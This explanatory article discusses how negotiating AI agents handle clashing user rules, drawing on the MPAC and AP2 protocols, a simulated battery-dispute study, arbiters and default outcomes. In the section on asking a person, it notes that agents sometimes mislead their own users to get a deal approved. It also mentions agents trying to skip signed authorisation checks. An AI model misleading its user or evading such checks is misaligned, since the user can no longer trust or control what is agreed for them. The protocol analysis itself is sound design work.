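An agent also has to show that its user set the rules it declares. MPAC can check an agent's credentials, but these don't show what Alice has authorised the agent to concede. AP2, the payments protocol that Google started, is better at showing what a user has authorised, at least for purchases. Work on AP2 is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group.

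AP2 treats any AI agent as a potential attacker. Ana therefore reviews and signs her conditions on a screen run by ordinary code, not a language model. Her signed conditions include her agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them. The shop must return a signed receipt whether it accepts or rejects the purchase. These documents are evidence of what Ana approved and what the shop agreed to sell. AP2 leaves others to decide how to use that evidence to resolve a dispute.

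Besides approving merchants and items, Ana can sign conditions on the payment. According to AP2's documentation, these can limit:

- the amount of one payment, or the total across repeated payments
- how often the agent may pay
- who receives the money and which payment method the agent uses
- the dates on which payment may happen.

This covers Ana's $600 maximum but not her ban on records. If someone defined a "no record" condition and Ben's shop didn't recognise it, the shop would have to treat the condition as failed. It could then return an error that brings Ana back to approve the purchase herself. This is sensible, because the shop would otherwise ignore rules it didn't recognise. But the shop checks the conditions at checkout, after it has recorded the conversation.

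An agent shouldn't be able to avoid these checks by dropping the signed conditions partway through. The Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a standard for the wider purchase process, requires any attempt to complete a purchase without the signed documents to fail once the two sides have agreed to use AP2 in the session. The protocol also has a checkout status for purchases that require escalation.

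### Two claims on the same batteries

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways for agents to settle competing claims, using a simulated power grid. Two agents controlled the same diesel generators and batteries. Grid power was expensive at the hour studied, so the cost agent's objective favored running the generators and discharging the batteries. The resilience agent's objective favored saving fuel and charging the batteries for emergencies. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept their objectives private.

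The agents either negotiated directly, went through an AI mediator, or submitted proposals to a fixed procedure. The procedure calculated a weighted average of the two proposals:

c = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the agents' proposed settings and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. Both weights start at 1. After that, each agent's weight is the distance of its first proposal from the latest average, divided by the distance of its current proposal. An agent that has halved its distance gets a weight of 2, so the procedure rewards compromise.

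Poudel and colleagues scored the results of 20 trials from 0, the worst outcome for an agent, to 1, the best.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| AI mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Simple average of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods beat the simple average, though the mediator barely did so for the cost agent. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made the results more consistent and fairer but less efficient. The gain in fairness doesn't show in the agents' average scores, which are furthest apart with the mediator. But results varied more with direct negotiation, and trials that favored opposite sides may have cancelled out in the average. That variation would matter to a user who negotiates only once.

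In one trial of the fixed procedure, the agents still disagreed after ten rounds. The resilience agent, which had cut its flexibility from 0.3 to 0.02, insisted on charging the batteries, while the other agent insisted on discharging them. The procedure then imposed its last weighted average. This probably discharged the batteries despite the resilience agent's refusal, since the final settings across the trials clustered around a modest discharge.

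That may be fine for preferences within one electricity company, but it would break a user's hard rule. For Ana and Ben's records, an equally weighted average of her zero days and his 90 is 45 days, which breaks both rules.

### What a declared rule reveals

Agents have to disclose something to find a clash, and some disclosures can do harm. In MPAC's current version, every participant receives every message. When Alice's agent declares that it will fix a security hole, all the participants learn that the hole exists, which is dangerous if they are rivals rather than colleagues. Qian and colleagues plan to let participants subscribe only to messages about particular resources, though a rival working on the same file would still see the declaration.

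A user's price limit is an obvious thing to keep private. In sample AP2 code that Chiao reproduces on a technical blog, the shopping agent must leave the user's price guidance out of the document it shares with the shop. The agent uses the guidance to filter products instead.

The current version of AP2 puts payment conditions in a separate document for the payment companies. But a shop can act as its own payment processor, so Ben might still see Ana's $600 maximum. By then the agents would have agreed on a price, so he could exploit it only on her next purchase.

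AP2 also requires the agent to reveal only the conditions that a check needs. The signing screen can add decoys to make it harder to tell how many conditions remain hidden. For example, if Ana approves a list of five shops, her agent can show Ben's shop its own entry without naming the other four.

Rules about privacy are harder to hide, because a request to leave an address off a receipt already suggests a reason for secrecy. The simplest protection is for the side with standard rules to publish them. Ben loses little by announcing a policy that he applies to every customer. Ana's agent can then privately compare his policy with her rules. It has to mention one of her rules only if they conflict with his policy and she still wants the laptop. If she no longer wants it, the agent can leave without telling Ben why.

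This doesn't work for two private individuals, because neither has a published policy. They could use a service that compares their rules and tells them only which subjects the rules conflict on, but they would both have to trust it with their rules.

### When to ask a person

When agents find a conflict they have no authority to settle, they usually ask a user. Each question is reasonable on its own, but they add up. If Ana's agent contacts 40 shops a week and one in five keeps records, she gets eight questions a week about records alone. She'll probably start approving them without reading them. In Pan, Lyu and colleagues' negotiations, having a user present stopped helping when the simulated user gave only stock replies, and a tired person's replies may be little better.

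An agent can ask fewer questions by first dropping any shop it can replace with one that is just as good for Ana. It should ask her only when an exception would benefit her, and tell her how: "This shop keeps chats for 90 days, and its laptop is $70 cheaper than the next one. Allow it?" She could then choose whether her answer applies only this time, whenever the agent deals with this shop, or to all shops.

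The wording matters because agents sometimes mislead their own users to get a deal approved. For important exceptions, ordinary code could fill in a fixed form and show it to Ana, much as AP2 does with purchases.

Ben can't answer a question about every customer either, so he would do better to decide in advance which exceptions his agent may grant and review only the unusual requests himself.

### An arbiter both sides accept

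Asking the users may only confirm that they disagree. MPAC then lets an arbiter make a binding decision, and the coordinator rejects decisions from anyone without the authority to make them. But this check relies on the session's policy, and whoever sets up the session could write that policy to suit themselves. MPAC also assumes that the coordinator is honest, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that verifying signatures and establishing trust between organisations remain unsolved. If Ben's shop ran the coordinator and appointed the arbiter, Ana would have no reason to accept the result, even if the procedure worked as designed.

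Qian and colleagues tested escalation by having a Claude agent arbitrate between other Claude agents. The test showed that the messages worked, but it couldn't show that two strangers would trust such an arbiter.

Users could list acceptable arbiters in their rule sets before their agents meet. The agents would pick at random from the names on both lists, and wouldn't deal if the lists had no name in common. This prevents either side from choosing an arbiter after seeing the dispute. The arbiter could still favor shops, because Ben's shop may use it hundreds of times while Ana uses it once, which gives it a business reason to keep shops happy. Published figures on how often shops and customers win before each arbiter would help to expose this bias.

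The cost of arbitration also has to be in proportion to the amount at stake. Few people would pay a human arbiter $100 to settle a question about a $500 laptop, so the arbiter for small sales will probably be an AI system or a marketplace employee. An arbiter's decisions can override Ana's ban on records only if she has already agreed to that.

### When nobody answers

People miss messages and arbiters can be slow, so every procedure needs a default. MPAC's freeze stops both sides from changing the contested files, but it hurts Alice more because her security hole stays open, while Bob's tidying is only delayed. A freeze favors whoever can live with things as they are, and that person has little reason to settle.

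If the agents discover a conflict over the conversation record after exchanging messages, and nobody answers their request for a decision, the default can settle the dispute.

| Default | What happens to the conversation | Who gains by not answering |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the record | The shop keeps it, because deleting it would be a change | Ben |
| Delete the record at the deadline | It disappears | Ana |
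| Lock the record for seven days, then delete it unless Ben reports a dispute | An outside service holds a copy that the shop can't read | Ana, unless there is a dispute |

If the freeze lasts 90 days, Ben gets everything his rule requires without anyone deciding that he should, while Ana can get almost everything she wanted by ignoring the question if the default is deletion. The locked copy protects some of Ben's evidence and most of Ana's privacy, but both users would have to accept it in advance.

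One way to choose is to ask who could have avoided the conflict more easily. Ben's shop can easily publish its policy once, for every agent to read before contacting the shop. If the shop didn't do this, the default should be to delete the record, because Ana's agent had no warning. If the shop did publish its policy and Ana's agent started the conversation anyway, the record should stay for as long as the policy states and the law allows, and any complaint Ana has would be about her own agent.
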